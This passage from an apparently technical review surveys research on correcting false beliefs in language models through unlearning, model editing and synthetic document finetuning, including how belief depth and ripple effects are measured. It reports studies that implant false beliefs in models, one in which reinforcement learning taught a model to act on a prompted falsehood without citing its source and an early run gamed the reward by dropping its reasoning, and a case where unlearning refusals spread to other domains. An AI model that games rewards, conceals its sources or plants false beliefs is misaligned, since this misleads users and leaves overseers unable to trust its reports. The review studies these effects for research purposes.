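Some selection can be automatic. *GRACE* (2026) uses gradients to choose both forget and retain examples, and reports better results than earlier selection methods with four unlearning objectives, including NPO and RMU. But gradients don't indicate whether a sentence is true. A model that classifies swallows as fish may also classify bats as birds, and a retain set made from its own output could preserve the second error. The developer therefore has to check the retain set for false statements as carefully as the other two sets.

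## Effects on related facts and on the model's other abilities

A developer who corrects a false belief in a model will also want to change the answers that follow from it, without changing answers that don't depend on it. But after training, the model often still gives answers that follow from the old belief and also loses true answers that merely resemble the training text.

### One corrected belief in a family tree

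*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented family in which Xavier Ross is Wyatt Ross's father and Camila Flores's husband. A model can deduce from these two facts that Wyatt is Camila's child. Suppose, unlike in the paper's data, that Wyatt's mother is Xavier's first wife, Dana Reed, and that a developer corrects the model's false belief that Camila is Wyatt's mother.

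| The model's belief before the correction | What should happen to it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wyatt's mother is Camila | Change to Dana | This is the false belief |
| Camila's child is Wyatt | Drop | It makes the same claim in reverse |
| Wyatt's maternal grandmother is Camila's mother, Rosa | Change to Dana's mother | It follows from the false belief |
| Wyatt's father is Xavier | Keep | True, but helps to derive the false belief |
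| Camila's husband is Xavier | Keep | True, but helps to derive the false belief |
| Camila is a banker | Keep | It has no connection to the correction |
| Wyatt's first language is Spanish | Unclear | The model may have guessed it from Camila's language |

The facts about Xavier cause the most trouble. Both are true and should stay, but a model can derive the false belief from them again by using the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's child. That rule is the error, since it fails for stepchildren. The belief that swallows are fish could arise in a similar way.

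If the rule had no exceptions, at least one of the two facts would have to be false, since true premises and a valid rule cannot give a false conclusion. The developer should then find the false premise and correct it too. Hiding private data is different because the target and its premises may all be true, so the developer must choose which true fact to remove.

### Whether the consequences change

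The standard test of an edit's consequences is RippleEdits, a benchmark from research on model editing. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, where they call the related changes that an edit requires its ripple effects. The benchmark's three subsets contain 4,000 edits in total, although the abstract gives the total as 5,000. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average, covering six criteria. The table applies these criteria to Wyatt's family and gives the accuracy of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, after editing. The ranges cover three editing methods, ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEND trains a separate network to adjust the gradients.

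| Criterion | Example after the correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Dana's child is Wyatt | 27–39% |
| Combining the new fact with one about its object | The job of Wyatt's mother is Dana's job | 17–38% |
| Combining the new fact with one about another subject | If Wyatt is the team captain, the captain's mother is Dana | 14–39% |
| Other names for the subject | The mother of "W. Ross" is Dana | At least 87% |
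| Preserving other correct answers | Dana's daughter is still her daughter | 20% or 100% with MEMIT, depending on the subset |
| Leaving other relations alone | Wyatt's birth year stays the same | 34–39% |

Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model knew beforehand. The last row therefore shows that editing one fact about a person made the model lose roughly six in ten of its correct answers about other facts that should have stayed the same.

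Across all the models tested, these editing methods had average accuracies between 38 and 66 percent. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better, beating ROME by an average of 29 percentage points with LLaMA 7B. So the model could infer many of the consequences from a correction in its prompt, but often couldn't after its weights were changed to produce the same fact.

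In a sample of ROME's failures on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer only about 20 percent of the time. It gave a non-answer such as "unknown" in 45 percent of cases, and a new wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest. After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on the edits' logical consequences was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5 percent for popular ones, probably because more facts depend on a popular subject.

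These models are old, and larger models generally did better in the same tests. Two of the three subsets also replaced a true fact with a false one. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that editing benchmarks commonly do this, and that it shows little about fixing errors. They cite an earlier finding that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistaken beliefs. Results for real corrections could therefore be worse.

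*RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that editing generally works less well on questions that need more intermediate steps. A developer can also work out some of the consequences of an edit and edit those too, as *ChainEdit* (2025) does using logical rules. In the family example, the rule that a mother's mother is a maternal grandmother would produce a second edit that replaces Rosa. The method only reaches consequences that its rules cover, and a rule without an exception for stepmothers would restore the original error.

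### Why the wrong facts change

Gradients explain why suppression may leave a consequence untouched and damage a true fact. If $f$ is the false text and $q$ any other text, a small gradient ascent step of size $\eta$ on $f$ changes the loss on $q$ by approximately

$$\Delta L(q) \approx \eta\, \nabla L(q)^{\top} \nabla L(f).$$

This is the Grad-Dot score from training-data attribution, multiplied by the step size. The score measures how much the two texts depend on the same weights in the same way, so a logical connection between them affects it only by changing that overlap.

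Suppose that only two weights matter and that the gradient is $(2, 1)$ for "Camila's child is Wyatt", $(2, 0)$ for the true statement "Camila's husband is Xavier", and $(0, 0.1)$ for the false statement "Wyatt's grandmother is Rosa". Unlearning "Camila's child is Wyatt" with a step size of 0.1 raises the loss on the true statement by 0.4 and on the false one by 0.01, so it suppresses the true statement 40 times as strongly.

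Research on real models fits this account. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes side effects mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal representations. *PrivUn* (2026) studied unlearning personal data and found that its effects spread through shared representations but did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks. *ChainEdit* describes Grad-Sim, a measure of gradient similarity that other researchers have used to analyse when an edit has its intended consequences.

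### Facts that lead back to the false belief

Wu and colleagues study the facts from which a suppressed claim follows. Let $K$ be the set of facts the model knows, $\mathcal{R}$ a set of logical rules, and $\Omega(K, \mathcal{R})$ everything that the rules allow someone to deduce from $K$. If unlearning removes the facts in $U$, it deeply unlearns a target fact $k$ when

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, \mathcal{R}).$$

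A set of facts $U^*$ is minimal if removing it blocks every deduction of $k$, but keeping any of its members would allow $k$ to be deduced. There may be several such sets. Recall is the largest share of any one minimal set that the method removed. Accuracy is the share of facts outside the set with the highest recall that the model keeps.

Suppose the target is "Camila's child is Wyatt", and the model also stores seven unrelated facts and two facts about Xavier, that he is Wyatt's father and that he is Camila's husband. One minimal set contains the target and the fact about Wyatt's father, and another contains the target and the fact about Camila's husband. A method that removes the target and one unrelated fact has a recall of 1/2, since it removes one of the two facts in either minimal set. Its accuracy is 7/8, since it keeps seven of the eight facts outside that set.

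Wu and colleagues trained four models on an invented world with 100 people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They then tried to make the models unlearn 55 family facts, one at a time. The table gives the average accuracy once recall reached at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Weight subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion weights | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
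| Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

A fourth method, which lowers the probability of words that a specially trained copy of the model is more likely to produce, scored 0.21 or less. No method reached 0.8 on both measures, which means that deeply unlearning a single fact also removed more than a fifth of the model's other facts. Gradient ascent could remove just the target with little loss, but blocking every deduction of some targets required removing more than ten facts.

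A perfect score on this test can be the wrong result when the belief being removed is false. In the family example, it would require the model to forget a true fact, either who Wyatt's father is or who Camila's husband is. The developer should instead teach the exception by training the model on the statement that Camila is Wyatt's stepmother. A version of the test for false beliefs should reward removing false premises and penalize removing true ones.

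### Correlated facts and degrees of confidence

Most facts don't follow from others with certainty. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore tested whether a suppressed fact remained a good guess. They took 200 real facts from a large knowledge base for each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and applied five unlearning methods. They then asked the model about related facts that might connect the subject of the target to its object in up to three steps. The model answered "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" to each, and they measured its uncertainty by the entropy

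$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each answer. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 give an entropy of about 0.33, while an even split between two answers gives 1. They kept a related fact if the model answered "Yes" with an entropy of 1 or less. A stronger model, o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how well the target could be inferred from these facts.

In one case, unlearning made the model uncertain whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto, with entropy rising from 0.25 to 1.13. But the model still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the suppressed fact from these two facts. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since the firm may not have designed every building the company owns. Testing the judge on false targets with similar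 supporting facts would show how often such guesses are wrong.

The table shows some of the results. The forgetting scores are the average relative fall in the judge's rating, so a fall from 5 to 4 counts as 0.2. The SCRUB method pushes the model away from its original predictions on the forget set while preserving its predictions on other data.

| Model, format of forget set, method | Forgetting: target alone | Forgetting: with related facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged | General knowledge (MMLU), before and after |
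|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sentences, SCRUB with LoRA | 0.21 | 0.03 | 99.7% | 63.3%, 63.1% |
| Llama, questions, NPO with LoRA | 0.69 | 0.59 | 93.6% | 63.3%, 63.3% |
| Llama, questions, SCRUB on all weights | 0.96 | 0.66 | 14.5% | 63.3%, 63.8% |
| Qwen, sentences, SCRUB with LoRA | 0.72 | 0.52 | 74.6% | 63.7%, 61.9% |
| Qwen, questions, NPO with LoRA | 0.06 | 0.00 | 92.9% | 63.7%, 64.1% |

Forgetting scores fell in every run when the judge could use related facts, and fell by more than 30 percent in over half the runs. Part of the drop came from facts the model held with little confidence, and unlearning looked more successful when Wei and colleagues counted only confident answers. A developer who checks only the model's firm beliefs may therefore miss several weak ones that together support the false claim.

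NPO with LoRA worked well on Llama but barely worked on Qwen, even though the format was the same. A developer can't assume that settings that work for one model will work for another of similar size.

### Which beliefs a rational agent would revise

The family example has so far left open what to do about Wyatt's first language. Hase and colleagues argue that such cases are a basic problem for model editing. The field borrows its goal from the philosophy of belief revision, which studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Philosophers have not agreed on a general answer.

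Part of the difficulty is that a correction can be consistent with many different sets of facts. If someone learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Negative statements often create the same ambiguity. Someone who learns that Camila is not Wyatt's mother still may not know who his mother is, and so may not know what else to believe about him.

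In the Bayesian account that Hase and colleagues use as their standard, a belief about Wyatt's language should depend on the probability of each possible mother:

$$P(\text{Spanish}) = \sum_m P(\text{Spanish} \mid m)\, P(m).$$

Suppose a child of Camila would have an 80 percent chance of learning Spanish first, and a child of Dana a 10 percent chance. If the model initially assigns a 90 percent probability to Camila being the mother and 10 percent to Dana, the probability that the child learned Spanish first is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$. After a correction that changes these probabilities to 5 percent for Camila and 95 percent for Dana, it should fall to $0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1 \approx 0.14$.

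If the correction only rules out Camila as Wyatt's mother, the 0.1 in the last term must be replaced by an average over all the other women who might be his mother. An average of 0.1 gives the same 0.14, but an average of 0.7 gives about 0.71, and the correction doesn't determine which average is right.

The right revision also depends on the model's other beliefs. If the model believes that Xavier has only ever been married to Camila, the correction casts doubt on that belief too. Rational agents with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same correction, so an answer that looks like a failed edit might be reasonable given the model's other beliefs. A bare correction also comes without its source or evidence, which a person would use to decide how far to trust it.

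To measure how far a model falls short of the Bayesian standard, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which some properties made others more likely. For example, a person's place of education affected their probable occupation. The researchers trained a model with 83 million weights on about 100,000 facts from this world and calculated what a Bayesian agent would believe after each of 5,000 requested edits.

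When an edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model always learned the edited fact but gave the right new answer to the dependent question only 1 percent of the time. The average gap between its probabilities for these answers and the Bayesian probabilities grew from 0.34 to 0.59. Editing hardly affected facts about other subjects. The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce one new sentence without revising anything else, but it doesn't show how a large model would behave, because this model was tiny and hadn't learned what words like "not" mean even before editing.

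### Replies to the problem

A developer can avoid much of the problem by stating the truth instead of only denying the error. "Wyatt's mother is Dana" rules out many more possibilities than "Wyatt's mother is not Camila". This is another reason to train the model on the true belief as well as suppress the false one.

Deciding what else should change is also easier for a correction than for an inserted falsehood, because most of the related questions have factual answers. One of the hardest examples in Hase and colleagues is a model edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, since nobody can say what the Apollo missions would then have brought back. By contrast, a developer can find out what language Wyatt learned first from a reliable source, without needing a theory of rational belief revision.

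The developer can then train the model on a full account of the corrected world, such as the universe context in synthetic document finetuning. For Wyatt, the context would name his mother and grandmother, state his first language, and explain that Camila is his stepmother. The author of the context then decides what to revise, instead of leaving it to the model. This approach works only for consequences the author thinks of, and an error in the context will appear in thousands of documents.

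A developer could use the model to help find the consequences of a correction. The model often reasons well from a correction in its prompt, so the developer could ask it related questions with the correction present, check the answers against outside sources, and train on the ones that are right. The developer can't count on the training step to do this reasoning. Hase and colleagues note that next-word training doesn't obviously teach a model to revise its beliefs, though they cite evidence that finetuned models sometimes rely more on sources that have proved informative.

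Complete consistency is too high a standard because, as Hase and colleagues point out, an agent with other goals should stop working out consequences at some point. A developer could reasonably limit coverage to facts within two steps of the correction, as Cohen and colleagues do in their tests, and more distant facts where an error would do harm.

### Damage to facts and abilities outside the target

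Unlearning a fact usually does the most damage to closely related facts. Wu and colleagues used gradient ascent to deeply unlearn a family fact in models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The models kept over 80 percent of their biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the other family facts. *RippleBench* (2025) grouped biology questions by their distance in meaning from the knowledge that Llama 3 was supposed to forget. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions close to that knowledge, and for nearly all methods the drop was smaller on more distant questions.

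*RippleBench* also found that accuracy fell much more on the original target questions than on the most closely related ones, including differently worded questions on the same topic. Developers will therefore overestimate how much the model has forgotten if they test only the original questions. If they test only general knowledge, they will underestimate the damage to related knowledge, because most questions in general-knowledge exams are far from the target topic.

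MMLU can miss large changes in a model's answers about neighbouring facts. Across 40 runs by Wei and colleagues, MMLU accuracy never fell by more than 4.3 percentage points, but in the worst run only 14.5 percent of answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. Some of this change may not reflect lost knowledge, because the model may have learned to avoid the word "Yes". In that run, the forget set consisted of questions to which the model had answered "Yes", and the tests of neighbouring facts used the same format. Training on plain sentences did much less damage, but it also removed less.

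Removing a whole subject is more likely to harm general ability than removing scattered facts. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, removing knowledge of dangerous biology with NPO lowered general knowledge by 14 points, far more than any drop Wei and colleagues saw after removing 200 scattered facts. Correcting a few beliefs is therefore unlikely to damage general ability much if training stops in time.

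Calibration is a separate risk. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence and 80 are right, so its error is zero. If training raises its confidence in the same answers to 99 percent, the error rises to 0.19 although accuracy hasn't changed.

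Suppression could easily make a model more confident in answers it already gives, since it can shift nearly all of the original claim's probability to a false paraphrase. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Wei and colleagues mainly measure side effects by checking whether answers stay the same, and Niwa and colleagues by checking whether answers are right. Neither method would detect that a model had become more confident in the same answers.

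### Changes in behaviour

Training a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly in areas the training didn't cover, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a case in which researchers used unlearning to stop models from refusing requests in one domain, either cybersecurity or safety. They measured refusals in seven domains, including bias, privacy, and medical and legal questions. The models also refused less often in some domains that the training had not targeted.

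Domains were more susceptible if the model's early layers represented them more similarly to the target. Adding ordinary training on a small set of examples from the affected domains largely restored the earlier behaviour there, while the rate of the targeted refusals stayed low.

This experiment removed a behaviour, not a factual belief, so it doesn't show that correcting a belief about swallows would make a model less safe. The more likely risk is a change in the model's style of answering. A model trained mainly to reject claims could learn to reject true ones, and one trained mainly to suppress "Yes" could learn to answer "No" or "Unknown".

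### Measuring and limiting the effects

Xu and colleagues distinguish specificity, which concerns changes to information outside the target, from utility, which concerns the abilities the model should retain. They recommend setting limits before testing for specificity, utility and how much of the target remains. An unlearning attempt passes only if it meets all three limits, so it fails if the model loses too many related facts, even if its general abilities remain good.

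| Effect | How to measure it | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences stay false | Questions one and two steps from the belief, some of them kept out of training | Correct the implied facts and state them in the reinforce set |
| Related facts restore the belief | Ask about possible premises, including weakly held ones | Correct false premises and teach exceptions for true ones |
| True neighbours change | Compare answers before and after, grouped by distance from the target | Add close neighbours to the retain set and shorten training |
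| General ability falls | A broad exam and tasks that require written reasoning | Add general text to training and stop at a set limit |
| Confidence becomes misleading | Calibration error on questions with known answers | Use a bounded objective, then rescale the probabilities |
| Behaviour changes | Rates of refusal, agreement and non-answers on unrelated prompts | Add examples from the affected areas |

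The rescaling in the fifth row is temperature scaling, which Wei and colleagues used to make the models' probabilities match their accuracy. It divides every logit by the same constant, so it changes how confident the model is without changing which answer it ranks first. It corrects general overconfidence but can't make a model confident about one subject and cautious about another.

Tests of neighbouring facts need to be large enough to detect small losses. With 200 questions and 90 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a real fall of 2 points could be hard to distinguish from chance. With 2,000 questions, the number Wei and colleagues used, it is about 0.7 points. The developer should also count gains and losses separately, since a model that loses 50 true answers and gains 50 others has the same accuracy as before.

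### Whether correction reorganises the whole belief space

Niwa and colleagues claim that their method goes beyond correcting individual beliefs and "effectively reorganizes the entire belief space". They suggest that the model learns general patterns of what to forget. Their evidence is that accuracy on new questions from the same datasets was 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points higher than the untouched models' accuracy.

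That gain is too indirect to support the claim. The main experiments didn't test whether facts implied by a corrected belief had changed, and they included no separate benchmark of general ability. A net gain also doesn't show how many answers changed. OLMo's roughly 130 extra right answers on HotpotQA could come from 130 gains and no losses, or from 400 gains and 270 losses. On the training questions, the method made about 2,500 of OLMo's right answers wrong.

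The stated ideal, a model that loses only the false beliefs behind its wrong answers, also conflicts with the claim. If a model believed that swallows are fish, it could meet this ideal by losing that belief and still believe that swallows lay their eggs in water. A model that had really reorganised its beliefs would also give up the second belief, because it was a consequence of the first.

The poor results in Cohen and colleagues and in Hase and colleagues give some reason to doubt the claim, but they don't refute it. Those experiments mostly changed single facts, while Niwa and colleagues trained OLMo on thousands of true and false explanations at once. Such broad training might improve how a model uses its knowledge, even if a single edit does not.

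The paper's evaluation questions could provide a better test of whether corrected beliefs spread to related ones. If they do, the gains should be largest on questions close in meaning to a corrected belief and should shrink with distance. Equally large gains at every distance would more likely mean that the model had become better at answering this kind of question. Without that comparison, the results show a small improvement on familiar types of question, but not whether the model's other beliefs changed coherently.

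## Testing whether the model has changed its belief

Suppose a developer has trained a model to treat swallows as birds, and it now answers "no" when asked whether they have gills. The model may have changed its belief, or it may have learned only that one answer or a habit of answering "no" to questions about swallows. The scores that unlearning researchers usually report can't distinguish between these possibilities.

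### Why the usual scores are weak

A low probability for the old sentence shows only that the model is unlikely to use that wording. Suppose a model can express the swallow belief in 20 ways, each with a probability of 0.03, for a total of 0.60. If training reduces one of these probabilities to zero, the model still has a 0.57 probability of expressing the belief, even if none of the lost probability moves to the other 19 wordings.

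Word overlap can mislead in both directions. "Swallows are not fish" contains every word of "Swallows are fish" in the same order, so a correct denial can score as perfect recall of the false claim. A paraphrase can score low and still give the old answer. Li and colleagues tried to make a model forget that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in English. The model's reworded answer repeated only three of the original's 13 words in order, but one of them was "English". A third standard score, the truth ratio, also wrongly indicated forgetting. It compares the probability of a reworded right answer with the probabilities of several wrong ones. In the version Li and colleagues used, lower means more forgetting, and it fell from 0.63 to 0.34.

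A single right answer is weak evidence because many models would give it. What matters is how much more often a model with the changed belief would give that answer than a model without it:

$$\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{belief changed})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{belief not changed})}.$$

If a corrected model and an uncorrected one would both say "no" 95 percent of the time when asked whether swallows have gills, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer is not evidence either way. If a corrected model explains how swallows breathe correctly 90 percent of the time and an uncorrected model 30 percent, one right answer favours the changed belief by 3 to 1, and five independent right answers favour it by $3^5 = 243$ to 1. Five rewordings of one question are far from independent, so they provide much weaker evidence than five different kinds of question.

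### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues designed their tests around this need for variety. They define belief depth as the extent to which the model uses a claim in related tasks and reasoning, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents genuine knowledge. They implanted 24 false claims, at four levels of plausibility, in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time.

| Grade | Number of claims | Example | What the claim conflicts with |
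|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed | Nothing in the training data, which ends earlier |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from their constitution in 2022 | The record of one event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
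| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |

The researchers compared prompting, the weight-editing method AlphaEdit, and synthetic document finetuning (SDF). For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one for each claim. Another language model then judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either.

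Three tests measured whether the model used a claim when not asked about it directly. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. In the task test, the model had to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a recipe. In the test of causal implications, it answered questions about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. In the third test, it made Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few plausible assumptions, of quantities such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

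Prompted models and SDF models both used the false claims in all three tests, though much less often in tasks when the claim was egregious. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Some effects of SDF extended to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

A further experiment shows why direct questions aren't enough. The researchers kept the training set at 40,000 documents but varied the number of prompts used to generate them, down to a single prompt that produced only paraphrases of one description. The number of prompts made little difference to how the model answered direct questions, but training on more varied documents made it use the claim much more widely in indirect reasoning.

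### Scrutiny and argument

A model can use a claim in a task without believing it, as an actor can stay in character. Slocum and colleagues therefore challenged each claim in three ways. They told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find what was false in a text that supported the claim. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

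Prompted models often abandoned their false claims when challenged. One of them stated that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent. When the researchers told it that this text came from a different model with some false beliefs, it correctly answered that 59 percent of voters had rejected the amendment, so the true answer had been available to it all along. SDF models mostly kept their claims and sometimes tried to persuade the opponent.

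| Test | Prompting | SDF, more plausible claims | SDF, egregious claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in tasks | Frequent, except for egregious claims | Frequent | Less frequent |
| Answering from first principles | Large drop | Small drop | Some claims fail |
| Finding the error in a supporting text | Often finds it | Usually misses it | Sometimes finds it |
| Debate | Often abandons the claim | Usually keeps it | Some claims fail |

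Beliefs could also depend on the test. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Another control supports the idea that scrutiny distinguishes belief from pretending. When the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, it scored well on open questions and multiple choice, but did badly once they also told it to examine its own reasoning. The debate was probably a weaker test, because the opponent in the published exchange about Kansas attacks the story's plausibility but never cites the actual result. It could have made a stronger case by using a newspaper article.

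Giving the model more time to reason had almost no effect. The researchers tried four ways of lengthening the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, up to about 1,200 tokens. Beyond that length, the model only repeated itself. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most about 10 percent of cases. This may be because SDF beliefs are firm, or because nobody has trained these models to use extra reasoning to question what they already believe.

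The plausibility of a claim before training predicted much of the outcome. The researchers gave the original model multiple-choice questions and measured how much probability it gave to the false answers. This probability accounted for roughly 60 percent of the variation between claims on most measures, while the model's own rating of how plausible a claim sounded was a much weaker predictor. Egregious claims, such as the claim that programmers commonly write a comment telling reviewers to ignore the code below it, also needed more varied training text. The rate of belief on open questions fell from 80 to 50 percent when the researchers used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, with the same number of training steps. Belief in the more plausible claims persisted after similar cuts.

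### What linear probes can and cannot show

A model could learn to defend a claim in conversation while still representing it internally as false. A linear probe tries to detect this. It is a simple classifier that takes the activations $h$ at one layer as input and computes

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on statements they know to be true or false. With two activations, $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$, a statement with activations $(1, 0.5)$ gets a probability of 0.82, and one with $(-0.5, 1)$ gets 0.12.

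A probe's accuracy on its training statements means very little. Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on 200 statements, and each layer of this model has 8,192 activations per token. With so many more activations than statements, a probe can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe is informative only if it also works on new statements about other subjects, as theirs did.

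With both prompting and SDF, this probe classified most of the implanted false claims as true and the original facts as false. But prompted models had given up the same kinds of claims under pressure, so passing a standard probe can't establish that a model holds a belief firmly. A system prompt may change how the model represents a statement during one conversation without changing its underlying knowledge.

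They then built a stricter, adversarial probe to test whether any single direction in the activations separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a model with eight billion weights and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They fitted the probe on 59 of these 60 facts, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every fact. They found a separating direction for most of the implanted falsehoods. The exceptions were SDF claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five SDF claims about events before it.

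This result doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probe detected. The implanted true facts controlled for the style of synthetic documents, but not for every difference. The researchers found that the probe responded to features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but also to features for things being normal or conventional. Their synthetic documents used words like "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have been responding to that.

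A developer can use a probe to test whether the model represents a corrected claim at one layer in a similar way to other claims it treats as true. The probe can't show whether the model uses that information when it answers, so a pass should count only alongside tests of behaviour. If the claim fails the test, the developer has reason to investigate further.

### From implanted falsehoods to corrections

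The findings of Slocum and colleagues apply to corrections only by inference. A model's firmly held false belief is like the true law of gravity in their experiments, because the new claim has to displace it. A correction could therefore hold up on direct questions and in tasks but fail when someone asks the model to reconsider. The instruction to reason from first principles could even bring back the error, because the model would reason from any other false beliefs it has about swallows.

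This comparison may be too pessimistic, because a true claim usually fits the rest of what a model knows. If a corrected belief still weakens under scrutiny, the developer should read the model's reasoning and look for a false premise that training did not correct.

A corrected belief should withstand challenge about as often as a comparable belief that the model had right from the start. It shouldn't withstand every argument, because the model would then be hard to correct if the developer had made a mistake.

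### Tests that a model has trained on

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* shows how a test loses value when it becomes a training target. To make a version of Qwen3-8B that believes facts listed in the prompt, the researchers finetuned it on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked field. They mainly measured the belief rate, which is the share of answers in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

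The condition about the source matters a lot. A larger model, with 27 billion weights, acted on the supplied fact in about 90 percent of answers, but it did so without citing the prompt in no more than 20 percent. It was mostly following the prompt openly, which a test that counted only the answer would have recorded as belief.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the fact and never mentioned the prompt. In one early run, the model reached a belief rate of 100 percent by writing almost no reasoning. The final version kept its reasoning and did better on questions unlike those in training. After two rebuttals, it still asserted the false fact in 55 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent before reinforcement learning and 0.6 percent for the original model. The researchers acknowledge that the reward could have taught the model to stop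 mentioning the prompt without changing how much it believed the fact.

As a check on behaviour, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations in the middle of the network would affect the final output and translates them into words. At each position, they counted how many of the ten strongest words came from a list of about 50 terms such as "wrong" and "mistaken". Just after reading a false fact in the marked field, the original model averaged 0.534 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true fact. The finetuned model averaged 0.013 after a false fact and 0.010 after a true one, so the lens readings gave almost no sign that the finetuned model recognized the false facts as false.

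There are two reasons for caution. First, training also lowered the count for false statements outside the marked field, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the model may have become less inclined to flag any falsehood. Second, the lens didn't reliably predict which facts a model would defend. After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to keep defending facts with higher counts against the rebuttals, with a rank correlation of −0.37, compared with 0.03 before.

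The same research found a side effect that direct tests of a claim would miss. When asked whether entities were real or fictional, models that had each learned a single false fact through ordinary SDF were more likely to judge invented ones, such as the "Ondari River", to be real. They gave the invented entities an average probability of 0.343 of being real, compared with 0.008 for the original model. This may be because the SDF documents describe made-up things confidently. If so, a correction taught through documents with invented experts and institutes carries a similar risk, even if its main claim is true.

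### Denying, inventing or admitting a gap

A model that has lost a false belief may state the truth, invent something else or admit that it doesn't know. *Unlearners Can Lie* treats this as a question of honesty and examines whether an unlearned model admits the gap, and still admits it when asked again. The researchers tested nine methods on models with seven and eight billion weights, using questions about dangerous biology. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn over heart risks, a model unlearned with RMU invented a description, and one unlearned with NPO repeated meaningless tokens.

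They asked a question, and if the model declined to answer or expressed uncertainty, they followed up once.

| Training | Declined the first time | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then practice at saying "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

Training the model to say "I don't know" produced the most refusals in this table, but the model kept refusing after a mild follow-up in only 41 percent of those cases. ReVa, the paper's own method, trains the model so that its activations on the texts to be forgotten resemble its activations when it declines a question. With ReVa, the model kept refusing about 75 percent of the time. A model can also refuse a question when it still knows the answer. After one method trained it only on refusals, the model declined many open-ended questions but still picked the right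 answers in multiple choice.

In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and models trained with gradient ascent or NPO chose it often. As a control, the researchers replaced that text with "I like the weather in California", and the models chose the option about as often. The models preferred the last option regardless of its content. Once the researchers shuffled the positions, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2 percent of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7 percent, both close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

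*Unlearners Can Lie* also counts it as dishonest to replace a forgotten fact with a plausible falsehood. This objection doesn't apply to correcting a false belief, because the replacement is true.

### Training on half of the changed facts

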